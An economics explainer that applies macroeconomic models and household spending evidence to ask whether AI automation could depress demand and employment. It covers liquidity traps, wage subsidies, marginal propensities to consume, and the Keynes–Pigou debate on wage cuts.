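Central banks gain nothing by cutting interest rates past the zero lower bound, because people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. The rate on safe bonds is closer to that limit than Fornaro and Wolf's rate of 4.7 per cent, which is the return on machines and buildings. These pay more than safe bonds because their owners can't sell them as easily. In a second version of the example, bonds pay 5 percentage points less, so the real rate on bonds starts at only 0.5 per cent.

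With the paper's parameters, AI then lowers the natural rate on bonds to about −0.4 per cent. If the central bank can't cut its rate below zero, output ends up only about 2 per cent above its starting level instead of 10, and about 6 per cent of workers have no job. Fornaro and Wolf call this an automation-driven liquidity trap. Firms also invest less because sales are weak, so the economy builds up less capital than it would have with full employment.

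A shortfall of less than half a percentage point in the rate cut does this much damage partly because spending in the model is so sensitive to interest rates. The trap also depends on Fornaro and Wolf's assumption that the real interest rate cannot fall below zero. In practice, central banks face a limit on the nominal rate, before inflation is subtracted. With inflation at 2 per cent, the real rate could fall to about −2 per cent, which would be more than enough here. If weak demand pulled inflation down towards zero, most of that room would disappear.

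It is uncertain whether AI would lower interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf cite *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Cho and Williams, 2026), which finds that the American labour share and the natural rate of interest have both fallen over the past 25 years. That fits the model, but Cho and Williams emphasise that the forces that change the natural rate also change the labour share. The two could have fallen together without one causing the other.

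Expected growth has the opposite effect, because people who expect to be richer borrow and spend more today, and firms invest more. Fornaro and Wolf accept that AI could strengthen demand for this reason if it speeds up scientific discovery. In Lenzu's account, a one-off gain in productivity would raise the natural rate temporarily, while permanently faster growth would raise it permanently. Extra saving by the rich and by people who fear for their jobs would lower it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the prospect of an AI boom raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point. A lasting rise of that size would be just enough to keep Fornaro and Wolf's economy out of the trap.

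### When saving pays for more capital

Saving by capitalists does not have to cause a slump. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, also assumes that workers spend all their wages and that capitalists value wealth for its own sake. But in his model, prices and interest rates always adjust so that investment equals capitalists' saving and everyone has a job.

As AI moves income to capitalists, they become willing to hold more capital at a lower return. The economy can then support a much larger stock of both AI and ordinary equipment. Workers have more equipment to use, so their wages rise even though their share of income falls. Interest rates rise during the investment boom, when firms need money to build, but end up lower than before. Caballero's final state, with higher wages and a lower real interest rate, is much like the one Fornaro and Wolf's economy reaches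 when the central bank keeps everyone employed.

In Caballero's model, the economy reaches that state only if investors overvalue AI for long enough to pay for the necessary capital. If they lose confidence too early, share prices collapse and the capital stock shrinks back to its old size. If they lose confidence later, share prices still fall but the capital remains.

Caballero's model is useful here mainly for narrowing down the cause of the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model. In both models, AI gives more money to people who prefer to save it, but output falls only when the interest rate doesn't adjust enough for firms to invest the extra savings. Caballero's model can't be used to estimate job losses, because nobody in it is ever unemployed.

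### Paying firms to employ people

If cutting rates causes inflation or runs into the zero lower bound, the government can pay part of firms' wage bills and fund this with a tax on capitalists, as Fornaro and Wolf propose. A cut in payroll taxes would work the same way, and would be simple to introduce because most rich countries already tax labour heavily.

In their example, a subsidy of 5 per cent would raise workers' share of income from 57 per cent back to 60. It would cost about 3 per cent of output, the amount of income that AI had moved to capitalists. In the simpler version of the model, where investment is fixed, the subsidy would return output to roughly its old level without a change in interest rates.

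The subsidy also holds prices down, because each worker costs the firm less. Sending everyone a cheque could support demand too, but it wouldn't lower firms' costs. In the early years, when the central bank has to choose between inflation and unemployment, a wage subsidy eases both problems. Later, if interest rates are stuck at zero, the subsidy supports sales and encourages firms to invest.

The subsidy's effect on investment changes when everyone already has a job. Workers spend the extra money, the central bank raises interest rates to prevent inflation, and firms invest less. Fornaro and Wolf therefore warn that governments would need to set the subsidy carefully, since too much support during a boom could slow productivity growth.

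The tax that funds the subsidy is less realistic, because each capitalist in the model pays a fixed sum that doesn't depend on profits or investment. A real government would probably have to tax profits or wealth, which might discourage some investment, or borrow the money and decide later what to tax. Taxing workers instead would undo much of the spending that the subsidy was meant to support.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would object that a subsidy of this size doesn't reduce automation. Fornaro and Wolf see that as an advantage, because they want to keep the productivity gains and deal only with the lost demand. In their example, machines do the newly automated tasks about 23 per cent more cheaply than people. A 5 per cent subsidy wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate, but one much above 20 per cent would make it cheaper to give some of those tasks back to people.

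## How much more the losers spend from each dollar than the winners

The slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, like every feedback ratio so far, depends on how much more workers spend from each dollar than owners do. The examples assumed MPCs of 0.25 to 1 for workers and mostly 0.03 to 0.20 for owners. Economists have measured both, but rarely in situations like automation. Most studies of workers look at a one-off payment, whereas someone replaced by AI may lose pay for years. Most studies of owners measure spending out of wealth rather than income.

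### Spending from a one-off payment

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in France, reported in *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2023). The researchers gave households €300 on prepaid debit cards and used data from their main bank accounts to measure the increase in their total spending. Households with an ordinary card increased their spending by 23 per cent of the €300 within a month, mostly in the first three weeks. For households whose card expired after three weeks, the figure was 61 per cent.

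People responded differently to the two cards, so they didn't treat all their money alike. They could have bought their usual groceries with the expiring card and left their own money in the bank. An MPC therefore depends partly on how the money arrives, and a figure from one kind of payment may not apply to another.

*MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) found that Norwegian lottery winners' spending peaked in the year of the win and returned to normal within five years. People with little money in the bank who won about $1,500 spent all of it within the year. People with ample liquid savings who won between $8,300 and $150,000 spent slightly less than half.

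American tax rebates have produced the widest range of estimates. In 2008, about 85 per cent of households received a cheque, for $1,000 on average, and the last two digits of a person's Social Security number determined when it came. Jonathan Parker and colleagues could therefore compare households paid earlier with those paid later, and they estimated that people spent 50 to 90 per cent of the money within three months.

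Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2025), in *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, reanalysed the same survey and estimated 30 per cent. One problem with the older method was that it compared some households with others that had already received their cheques and might still have been responding to them. In the corrected estimates, the whole 30 per cent went on motor vehicles.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the different periods they cover. The French figure covers one month, the American figures about three months, and the Norwegian figures a year.

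### Spending after losing a job

Studies of unemployment give some idea of how workers who lose their jobs to automation would cut their spending. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used the bank records of 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. Spending on nondurable goods and services fell by 6 per cent when the job ended and by less than 1 per cent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, usually after six months, spending fell by 12 per cent in a single month. Households cut back even on groceries and medicines, and their spending stayed low for at least five months.

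That last drop is surprising because people knew when their benefits would end. Being unable to borrow can explain why a household spends a rebate as soon as it arrives, but not why it fails to save for a fall in income that it knows is coming. Ganong and Noel could reproduce the pattern only with a model in which some households are impatient or short-sighted. In their estimates, these households made up about a third of those whose benefits ran out. Workers who have heard for years that AI may replace them could therefore still have few savings when it does.

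Patterson estimated an MPC from job loss by comparing people who became unemployed with people who kept their jobs in a long-running American household survey. She found that spending fell by about 50 cents for each dollar of lost pay. She reports an estimate of 40 cents from Ganong and Noel's bank records.

In a later appendix, Patterson compared job loss directly with the 2001 and 2008 rebates, counting only nondurable spending. The average MPC was 0.41 for job loss and 0.25 for rebates. Orchard and colleagues found that the 2008 rebate had no effect on nondurable spending, so the true difference may be larger.

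Patterson measures the loss in earnings before tax, so her 50 cents already reflects the lower tax people pay when they earn less. The feedback formula deducts tax separately, so using 0.5 in it would count the tax twice. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, a dollar of lost pay reduces take-home pay by 75 cents. A 50-cent cut in spending is 67 per cent of that, so the right input is 0.67.

### Why a lasting loss of pay has a larger effect

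Suppose a woman of 45 expects to retire at 65 and live to 85, and spreads her money evenly over her life. Ignoring interest, she would spend $25 a year from a $1,000 rebate. A pay cut of $1,000 a year until she retires would cost her $20,000 altogether, so she would reduce her spending by $500 a year. Her yearly MPC is 0.025 for the rebate and 0.5 for the pay cut.

Few people plan this carefully, and a household with no savings has to cut its spending by the full amount whether the loss is temporary or permanent. How long the loss lasts therefore matters most for people with savings. They also respond least to rebates, so rebate studies are a particularly poor guide to how they would react if AI ended their careers.

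Studies of one-off payments can still help to estimate the effect of a lasting loss. Suppose a household that loses a single dollar cuts its spending by 50 cents in the first year, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in each of the next two. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern resembles the Norwegian one. If the household loses a dollar every year, the later effects of the first loss add to the immediate effects of the next:

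| Year | Cut in spending after losing $1 once | Cut in spending after losing $1 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| 3 | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| 4 | $0.05 | $0.85 |
| 5 | $0.05 | $0.90 |

The last column assumes that each year's loss comes as a surprise. A household that realised at once that the loss was permanent would probably cut its spending sooner.

Over a quarter, then, savings can offset most of the effect of a lost job on a household's spending. Over a year, the household cuts its spending by perhaps half of the income it has lost, and over several years by most of it. Over a lifetime, a family can keep up its spending only by leaving less to its heirs. A worker who finds another job at lower pay loses fewer dollars, but her MPC for the dollars she keeps losing rises over time in the same way.

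### Converting owners' spending from wealth to income

Studies usually find that people spend only a few cents a year from each extra dollar of wealth, but that dollar is a one-time gain, whereas pay and profit come in every year.

To convert one into the other, let *v* be the MPC out of wealth and *V* the amount by which an extra dollar of yearly profit raises the value of the company. Owners' MPC out of profit is then

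c_p = v × V

If investors require a return of 5 per cent and expect the profit to last for ever, *V* is 1/0.05, or $20. If they expect competitors to take it away after five years, *V* is only $4.33. Dividends don't need a separate calculation, because paying one moves wealth from the share price to the owner's bank account.

*Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), estimates *v* from national data. Americans spent about 3.3 cents a year from each extra dollar of household wealth before 2012 and have spent about 2.7 since. The note attributes most of the decline to high earners' growing share of wealth. The top fifth of households by income spend only 0.8 cents from an extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else spends 7.5. For an extra dollar of housing wealth, the estimate is about 5 cents, compared with just over 1 cent for shares.

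Bayraktar used these estimates to calculate the 1.6 cents mentioned earlier. The wealthiest tenth of Americans own 87.4 per cent of the shares held by households, so he applies an MPC of 0.8 cents to that part and 7.5 cents to the remaining 12.6 per cent. The result is probably a little high, because the same people seem to spend less from a gain in shares than from a gain in the value of their home. Beach and colleagues found that differences in who owns shares and houses explain only about half of the gap between the two MPCs.

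Other estimates are higher. In a Bank of France note, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) attribute about half of the 2.1 per cent growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth. Chinn, on Econbrowser, says this result rests on an MPC of about 2.7 cents per dollar of share wealth, although in the Federal Reserve note the same number covers all kinds of wealth. Beach and colleagues also cite a study of American regions by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and co-authors, which found an MPC close to 3.5 cents for stock wealth. In *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*, Ma (2025) gives 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.

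| Estimate | MPC out of wealth | Owners' MPC if the profit lasts five years | Owners' MPC if it lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues, top fifth by income | 0.8 cents | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Beach and colleagues, shares | 1.0 cent | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Bayraktar, AI profits | 1.6 cents | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Chinn on Bigot and Espic, shares | 2.7 cents | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Ma, shares | 5.0 cents | 0.22 | 1.00 |

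The last two columns, which are original calculations, show that a low MPC out of wealth doesn't imply a low MPC out of income. If investors expect AI profits to last, owners who spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth would spend 54 cents of each dollar of profit. That is about as much as workers cut from their spending per dollar of lost income in the first year after losing a job, so the first-round change in demand would be close to zero. At 5 cents, owners would spend the whole dollar of profit, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower estimates for the people who own most of the shares.

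Owners' spending may also come at the wrong time to offset layoffs. Share prices rise when investors begin to expect higher profits, which can be years before the companies earn them. If Bigot and Espic are right, owners were already spending part of their expected gains in 2025. When companies later cut jobs and report the expected profits, their share prices should not rise further. Workers then cut their spending while owners keep theirs at its higher level. If profits turn out lower than investors had hoped, both groups cut back at the same time.

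It is unclear how much of this early spending is due to AI. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that higher share prices linked to AI added only 0.1 percentage points to American growth in 2025. Bigot and Espic's estimate covers gains in all kinds of wealth, and is equivalent to about 0.7 points of GDP growth, since consumption is nearly 70 per cent of GDP.

Bayraktar also tries to compare the gains from AI with the losses. He assumes that for each dollar of AI gains, exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of pay and other workers gain half a cent. The other workers' gain and owners' 1.6 cents of spending together offset about 86 per cent of the loss. Both pay figures are assumptions, so the calculation doesn't measure how much exposed workers have lost. It does show how finely balanced such a comparison can be, because the net loss becomes a net gain if other workers gain 0.9 cents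 instead of 0.5.

### Whether well-paid workers can keep spending

The people most exposed to AI tend to earn more than average. Bayraktar cites Pew Research Center figures that put average pay at $33 an hour in the most exposed jobs and $20 in the least exposed. Patterson found lower MPCs among older and better-paid workers. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, which followed American households from 1999 to 2013, also found that wealthier ones change their spending less when their income changes.

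But a high salary doesn't guarantee savings that a household can draw on. Many professionals have most of their wealth in a house and a pension, neither of which they can easily use to pay bills. In the Norwegian data, the size of the prize, the winner's age and liquid assets predicted how much people spent. After Fagereng and colleagues controlled for these, income and education made no systematic difference. Even people with plenty of cash had high MPCs in Boehm and colleagues' experiment.

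A mortgage makes the drop in spending larger. Suppose a couple take home $6,000 a month, pay $2,000 on their mortgage, spend $3,500 on other things and save $500. One of them then loses a job that brought in $3,000 a month. They can make up $500 by no longer saving. If they have nothing in the bank and want to keep the house, the other $2,500 must come out of the $3,500 they spent in shops and restaurants. They cut their spending by 83 cents for each dollar lost.

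Higher pay can also offset the effect of a lower MPC on lost demand. If owners have an MPC of 0.1, replacing a worker who earns $33 an hour and has an MPC of 0.4 reduces first-round demand by $9.90 for each hour of work. Replacing a worker who earns $20 an hour and has an MPC of 0.6 reduces it by $10.

A worker's age may matter as much as her pay. If companies use AI mainly to avoid hiring graduates, the losers will be young people with few savings, whose MPCs are higher in Patterson's estimates. If companies replace experienced staff in their fifties, more of the losers will have savings to fall back on.

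### Whether Patterson's finding applies to AI

Patterson finds that recessions hit high-MPC workers hardest, and the differences between groups are large. Young Black men on very low wages have an MPC above 1, and their earnings fall by about 2 per cent when GDP falls by 1 per cent. White women and other non-Black workers over 55 with mid-range pay have much lower MPCs, and recessions hardly affect their earnings.

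This pattern probably doesn't apply to the jobs AI removes directly. Firms cut those jobs because software can do them, and many of the workers are well-paid office staff whose jobs are fairly safe in a normal recession. An estimate of the first-round change in demand should therefore use the MPC of the workers AI replaces, without Patterson's adjustment.

The later rounds are more like an ordinary recession. When a displaced accountant stops eating out, the restaurant loses business and lets the same waiters go. Patterson found larger job losses in areas where the workers hit hardest by recessions also had the highest MPCs. All of the difference came from businesses, such as restaurants, that sell mainly to local people. Her finding that heavier losses among high-MPC workers raise the average MPC by 20 per cent is thus a reasonable guide to what happens after the first round.

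### Fear of losing a job

People who still have jobs may also spend less because they are afraid of losing them. An MPC doesn't capture this, since their income hasn't changed. Morten Ravn and Vincent Sterk (2017) modelled how this fear can reinforce itself. Workers who expect layoffs save more, so firms sell less and hire fewer people. Jobs become harder to find, which gives those still employed another reason to save.

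Even a small change in saving by workers who keep their jobs could matter, because they far outnumber those who lose them. If AI replaces two of 100 equally paid workers, and those two cut their spending by 55 cents for every dollar of pay they lose, their combined spending falls by 1.1 times one worker's wage. If the other 98 start saving an extra 1 per cent of their pay, their combined spending falls by almost one worker's wage, which nearly doubles the total fall in workers' spending.

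There is some evidence that fear has this effect. Bigot and Espic model consumption using income, wealth, credit and changes in the unemployment rate. They found that changes in unemployment had an especially large effect on consumption in the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, even after accounting for lost income. Precautionary saving would explain this, but so could other changes in a crisis, such as closed shops.

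Ganong and Noel's results suggest that the effect may be limited. Many of the unemployed households in their data knew when they would lose income and still didn't save for it, so people with a secure monthly salary might not save much for a loss that may never come. Precautionary saving also tends to be temporary. Once a household has saved as much as it thinks it needs, it can go back to spending its income and then cope with a later loss without cutting back so sharply.

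Fear can also reduce spending before any layoffs, since it depends on what people expect AI to do. An estimate that starts from the number of jobs lost would miss this early fall.

### From households to the whole economy

Even perfect measurements of household MPCs wouldn't be enough to determine how much total spending falls. Rebate studies compare households with one another, so they can't measure how prices, wages and other people's incomes change when millions of people change their spending at once.

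Orchard and colleagues used the 2008 rebates to test whether the older, higher estimates are plausible for the whole economy. They calculated from Parker's estimates what Americans would have spent on new vehicles without the rebates. Spending would have fallen from $17 billion in March 2008 to less than $3 billion in June, then recovered to about $14 billion a month in August and September. Actual spending never fell below $12 billion a month during the recession. It is very hard to believe that spending would have collapsed just before the worst of the financial crisis and recovered as the crisis arrived.

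They then built a model using their own lower MPC of 0.3, with all the extra spending going to vehicles. Carmakers couldn't quickly increase production, so the extra demand raised prices, and other households that could wait put off buying a car. Those delays cancelled most of the increase, and total consumer spending rose by only 6 cents for each dollar of rebates.

Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub (2024) reach a very different conclusion with a model in which households spend at least half of a one-off payment within a year and the rest over the following several years. Each later round of spending is also spread over several years, so the effects build up over time if the central bank holds the real interest rate constant. Orchard and colleagues object that people spent the 2008 rebates within weeks or a few months, and that there is little sign in the data of spending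 continuing for years.

The 6 cents would be a poor guide to AI job losses, though, because workers who lose their jobs cut back on much more than cars. In Ganong and Noel's data, they bought fewer groceries and medicines, which shops can supply in larger or smaller quantities without much change in price. In Orchard and colleagues' model, if households spend the same 30 cents on nondurable goods instead of vehicles, total consumption rises by 40 cents. This is a multiplier of 1.33, close to the 1.43 that the simple formula gives for an MPC of 0.3.

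Timing also weakens the comparison. A family can wait six months for car prices to come down after a rebate, but if displaced workers buy fewer cars for years, other people can't make up for it just by buying theirs a little earlier. Lower prices would still attract some buyers, so the model's argument still partly applies. The strongest lesson from Orchard and colleagues is that the highest household MPCs, of 0.5 to 0.9 within three months, shouldn't go into a multiplier.

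### A range for each MPC

The table gives ranges for spending per dollar of after-tax income, which are judgements based on the studies above. They leave out any effect of fear on spending by people who keep their jobs. The figures for owners cover only household spending, so any new investment by firms has to be added separately.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, first year after the loss | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
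| Workers, after several years | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Owners, first year after the layoffs | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Owners, after several years | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For workers, the first-year range runs from the bank-record estimate of 0.4 to Patterson's 0.5 after adjusting for tax. The low end also suits well-paid people with savings. It is no lower because people who lose their jobs usually lose much more money than a rebate provides, and for longer. An MPC below 0.4 would be reasonable for a rebate. The second range is higher because most savings have run out after several years. It is below the 1.0 that Fornaro and Wolf assume because some households own enough, or saved enough of their pay, to avoid cutting their spending by the full amount.

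Owners' first-year figures are low because share prices may already have risen before the layoffs. An MPC of zero means that investors had expected all of the extra profit. If profits last, the central figure of 0.25 over several years lies between the results based on the Federal Reserve's estimate for shares and on Bayraktar's 1.6 cents. The low figure fits a case where investors pay only $10 for an extra dollar of profit because they expect competition to reduce it. The high figure is close to the result based on 2.7 cents. The regional study that Beach and colleagues cite would imply an even higher MPC, though some AI profits go to foreign shareholders, who spend little of their gains in the United States.

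The gap in MPC between workers and owners is therefore about 0.45 in the first year and 0.5 after several years. Uncertainty about owners matters at least as much as uncertainty about workers. If workers' MPC is 0.6 and owners' is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and almost no further jobs are lost, whereas MPCs of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a gap of 0.8. With the central values, a labour share of 60 per cent, a 25 per cent tax and 10 per cent imports, the feedback ratio is about 0.25 in the first year and 0.33 later. Raising the average MPC by Patterson's 20 per cent in the later rounds increases these ratios only to 0.26 and 0.37.

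## Whether lower wages bring jobs back or cut demand further

An employer can keep a worker but pay her less because AI software could do much of her work. She then spends less, as a dismissed worker would, but she also costs less to employ, so the firm has less reason to replace her. Economists have argued since the 1930s about which effect is larger. The feedback formula includes only the lost spending.

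### Whether AI has lowered pay

Some American data suggest that AI has lowered wages. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations in finance, information, professional services and similar industries by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. By 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to pay in barely exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. By 2026, the gap was 8.7 per cent in advertised pay and 10.8 per cent in starting pay. Junior staff lost the most, including junior staff over 40.

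The rate at which exposed workers moved directly to new jobs also fell by more than a quarter, and pay had less influence on whether they left. Azar and colleagues take this as a sign that employers have gained power to set wages.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) found a smaller loss in a national survey. A typical graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3 per cent less than if her pay had followed the trend in unexposed occupations. Less educated workers lost considerably less.

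Other researchers found no fall in wages. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth across 205 American occupations since late 2022. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss, ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1 per cent. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that pay in exposed British occupations has been falling behind since 2017, and that this trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared.

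Firms may also be cutting hiring instead of pay. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used share prices to measure how exposed companies were to AI agents. After a major coding agent came out in September 2025, more exposed companies advertised fewer jobs, with most of the drop in junior roles, but the wages they advertised didn't fall.

Average wages can hide pay cuts when hiring changes. If a firm stops taking on juniors, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Davis reports that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7 per cent after late 2022, while employment there fell by 5 per cent. Azar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing starting pay within the same firm, occupation and city.

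Most of these studies compare one group of workers with another, so they can't show whether AI has lowered total pay. According to the trade publication CFO Dive, Chicago Fed researchers found that wages rose between 2019 and 2024 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

Autor and Kausik found that American pay rose partly because the labour share fell. They estimate that a further 1 per cent fall in the share would raise wages by 2.4 per cent. This would require output per hour to rise by about 3.4 per cent.

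That estimate is fragile because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the units. They measure capital in dollars. If they had used thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative, and the formula would imply that a lower labour share reduces wages. Autor and Kausik also warn that wages would fall if the labour share dropped because employers had gained market power, which Azar and colleagues think is happening. Even if the average wage rises, demand can fall short when workers' spending grows more slowly than what the economy can produce.

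### A 5 per cent pay cut or 5 per cent fewer jobs

Suppose 100 people each earn $100 a week. In one case, software takes over the work of five people and their employers dismiss them. In the other, employers keep everyone but cut their pay to $95. Either way, weekly payroll falls from $10,000 to $9,500 and owners gain $500.

The table uses the central MPCs from the previous section, a 25 per cent tax rate and a 10 per cent import share. The only change is to workers' MPC in the first year after a pay cut, which is 0.40 instead of 0.55 because savings can cover a small loss for longer.

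| | Jobs lost directly | Further jobs lost, first year | Further jobs lost, after several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dismissals | 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5% pay cut for everyone | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The pay cut eliminates far fewer jobs in total, but once savings have run out it does the same damage to other businesses. If workers who earn a third of all wages took the 4.9 per cent loss that Azar and colleagues estimate, and nobody else's pay rose, payrolls would be 1.6 per cent lower and about 0.5 further jobs in every 100 would eventually disappear.

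Lower pay also saves jobs, because it makes people cheaper relative to machines. How many it saves depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in firms' capital per worker when the relative cost of labour changes by 1 per cent. Autor and Kausik cite estimates from 0.5 to 1.5. For a given output, the percentage of jobs saved is the pay cut times this elasticity times the capital share. A 5 per cent cut therefore saves between 1 and 3 jobs in 100. Continued spending by each of those workers saves about a third of a job elsewhere.

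After several years, the net result ranges from a loss of 0.3 jobs to a gain of 2.3 jobs per 100 workers. The two effects cancel at an elasticity of about 0.6, so on most estimates the pay cut adds some jobs.

AI may be different from the machines behind those estimates. In Citrini's scenario, an agent costing $200 a month replaces a product manager on $180,000 a year. A 5 per cent pay cut would save her employer $9,000 a year, far too little to change its decision. Pay cuts protect jobs only where AI costs almost as much as a person. Firms that keep their staff also order fewer machines, which lowers investment. And workers may cut their spending long before firms change how they produce.

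### Why falling wages narrow the automation trap but don't close it

In the main version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, wages are fixed and competing firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its rivals lose. In an extension, wages fall as automation leaves more people looking for work. The paper cites evidence from more than a dozen countries that wages are lower where unemployment is higher.

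The next table shows results for the extension, using the same values as the earlier table for this model, including an AI cost of $30 a task. The figures are original calculations for a sector with very many firms.

| Wage | Tasks automated by competing firms | Tasks automated if firms acted together | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 70% | 35% | $51.00 |
| $90 | 60% | 28.5% | $52.20 |
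| $80 | 50% | 22% | $52.00 |
| $60 | 30% | 9% | $47.40 |
| $40 | 10% | 0% | $37.20 |
| $30 | 0% | 0% | $30.00 |

A lower wage reduces what a firm saves by automating a task, so firms automate less. It also reduces the sales lost with each dismissal, because the worker had less to spend. But a firm's share of those lost sales depends only on how many competitors it has. In a sector of seven firms, each firm bears one seventh of the lost sales and ignores the rest, whatever the wage.

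Excess automation therefore stops only when wages are close to the cost of AI. At a wage of $32, automating a task saves $2 and costs the sector $11.20 in sales. If the sector has five firms, the firm that automates would lose $2.24 of its own sales, which is more than it saves, so it would keep the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution" because by then workers earn little more than the AI costs.

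Workers' total income rises slightly when the wage drops from $100 to $90, because the lower wage saves so many jobs. This result depends heavily on the illustrative numbers, in which the 10 per cent pay cut raises the number of jobs by a third. The elasticities above imply a rise of only 2 to 6 per cent.

### Keynes on a general cut in wages

In chapter 19 of the *General Theory*, Keynes examined the standard argument that wage cuts reduce unemployment by lowering costs and prices, which leads customers to buy more. He accepted this for a single industry, because most of its customers earn their living elsewhere. But when everyone's pay falls, the customers have less to spend too. Economists who applied the argument to the whole economy were assuming that total spending would not fall, which they needed to prove.

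Suppose employers respond to a general wage cut by hiring more people and producing an extra $100 of goods a week. With an MPC of 0.8, the people who receive that $100 as income buy only $80 more. Firms can't sell the other $20 at the price they expected, so they make a loss and dismiss the new workers. The extra jobs last only if investment rises by $20 or people spend everything they earn.

Keynes concluded that a wage cut can raise employment only by changing the interest rate, the return firms expect on investment, or how much of their income people consume.

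Keynes thought wage cuts would probably reduce consumption. Lower wages and prices move income from workers to other groups, and from business owners to people with fixed money incomes, who tend to be richer.

Lower wages encourage firms to invest if they believe wages will fall no further, because they can invest before costs rise again. If they expect wages to keep falling, they wait. An expected fall of 2 per cent in wages over the coming year discourages investment about as much as an interest rate 2 points higher. A country can also gain exports if its wages fall relative to wages abroad, though it then earns less for each unit it sells.

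A more promising way for lower wages to bring jobs back is through interest rates. When wages and prices fall, people need less cash for everyday purchases, so interest rates fall if the amount of money stays the same. Keynes said that relying on wage cuts to do this would amount to "monetary management by the Trade Unions". A central bank can get the same result by creating money, without years of wage disputes and without making debts harder to repay.

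AI seems likely to produce the slow decline in wages that Keynes considered most harmful. As the technology improves, pay in exposed occupations could fall year after year, and employers would have no reason to think it had reached its lowest point. However, Keynes treated firms' equipment as fixed, so he left out the jobs that lower pay saves by making people cheaper relative to machines.

### Pigou's reply and the problem of debt

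Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist whose work Keynes had criticised, replied in *The Classical Stationary State* (1943) that when prices fall, the money people already hold buys more. This makes them richer, so they have less reason to save and they consume more. If wages and prices fell far enough, this extra consumption would restore full employment even if interest rates couldn't fall. Economists call this the Pigou effect.

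Michal Kalecki answered in 1944 that most money is also somebody's debt. Bank deposits are largely matched by loans, so falling prices make depositors richer and borrowers poorer. The private sector as a whole gains from falling prices only on money that no private borrower owes, such as banknotes.

The Pigou effect appears small in an illustrative calculation. Suppose such money is worth 20 per cent of GDP and prices fall by 5 per cent. Its holders gain 1 per cent of GDP, and if they spend 3 cents of each dollar gained, consumption rises by 0.03 per cent of GDP. Suppose also that households outside the top fifth owe the top fifth debts worth 50 per cent of GDP. The same fall in prices moves wealth worth 2.5 per cent of GDP from borrowers to lenders. The Federal Reserve estimates that the borrowing group spends 7.5 cents from a dollar of wealth and the lending group 0.8 cents. At those rates,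 the transfer reduces consumption by 0.17 per cent of GDP, more than five times the Pigou effect.

Keynes warned that a large fall in wages and prices could also make heavily indebted businesses insolvent and severely harm investment. In her *Introduction to the Theory of Employment*, his colleague Joan Robinson rejected wage cuts for the same reasons.

American prices were still rising in late 2026, so lower pay would be more likely to slow inflation than to make prices fall. Borrowers would still lose, because when they took on their debts they expected inflation to reduce the real value of those debts faster.

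### How the central bank's response decides the result

Modern central banks set an interest rate and adjust it as inflation changes, rather than fixing the amount of money. *Notes for a New Guide to Keynes (I)* (Gali, 2013) tests Keynes's argument in a standard model with such a central bank, where firms and workers change prices and wages only occasionally.

Employment in the model depends on how much people want to buy, which depends on present and expected real interest rates. If the central bank holds the real rate constant, a wage cut has no effect on employment. But lower wages reduce inflation, and if the central bank responds by cutting its rate by more than inflation has fallen, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. People then spend more, and employment rises.

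Gali simulates a 1 per cent cut in payroll tax, which lowers the cost of labour as a wage cut would. Employment hardly changes if the central bank moves its interest rate by barely more than one point for each point of inflation, but rises substantially if the bank moves it by two.

All households in this model are alike, so it leaves out the gap between workers' and owners' MPCs. Gali notes that if some households spend all their pay, a wage cut can reduce demand directly. The central bank would then have to cut rates further to raise employment. At the zero lower bound it can't, so if people expect lower wages to bring lower inflation, the real interest rate rises and the wage cut can destroy jobs. A single country in the euro area has a similar problem, because the European Central Bank is unlikely to change its rate for one member.

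### Wage-led and profit-led economies

In a model that Amit Bhaduri and Stephen Marglin published in 1990, a lower wage share can either reduce total demand (a "wage-led" economy) or raise it (a "profit-led" economy). With the central long-run MPCs and a 25 per cent tax, moving 1 per cent of GDP from wages to profits cuts consumption by about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Investment and net exports together would have to rise by more than that for the economy to be profit-led.

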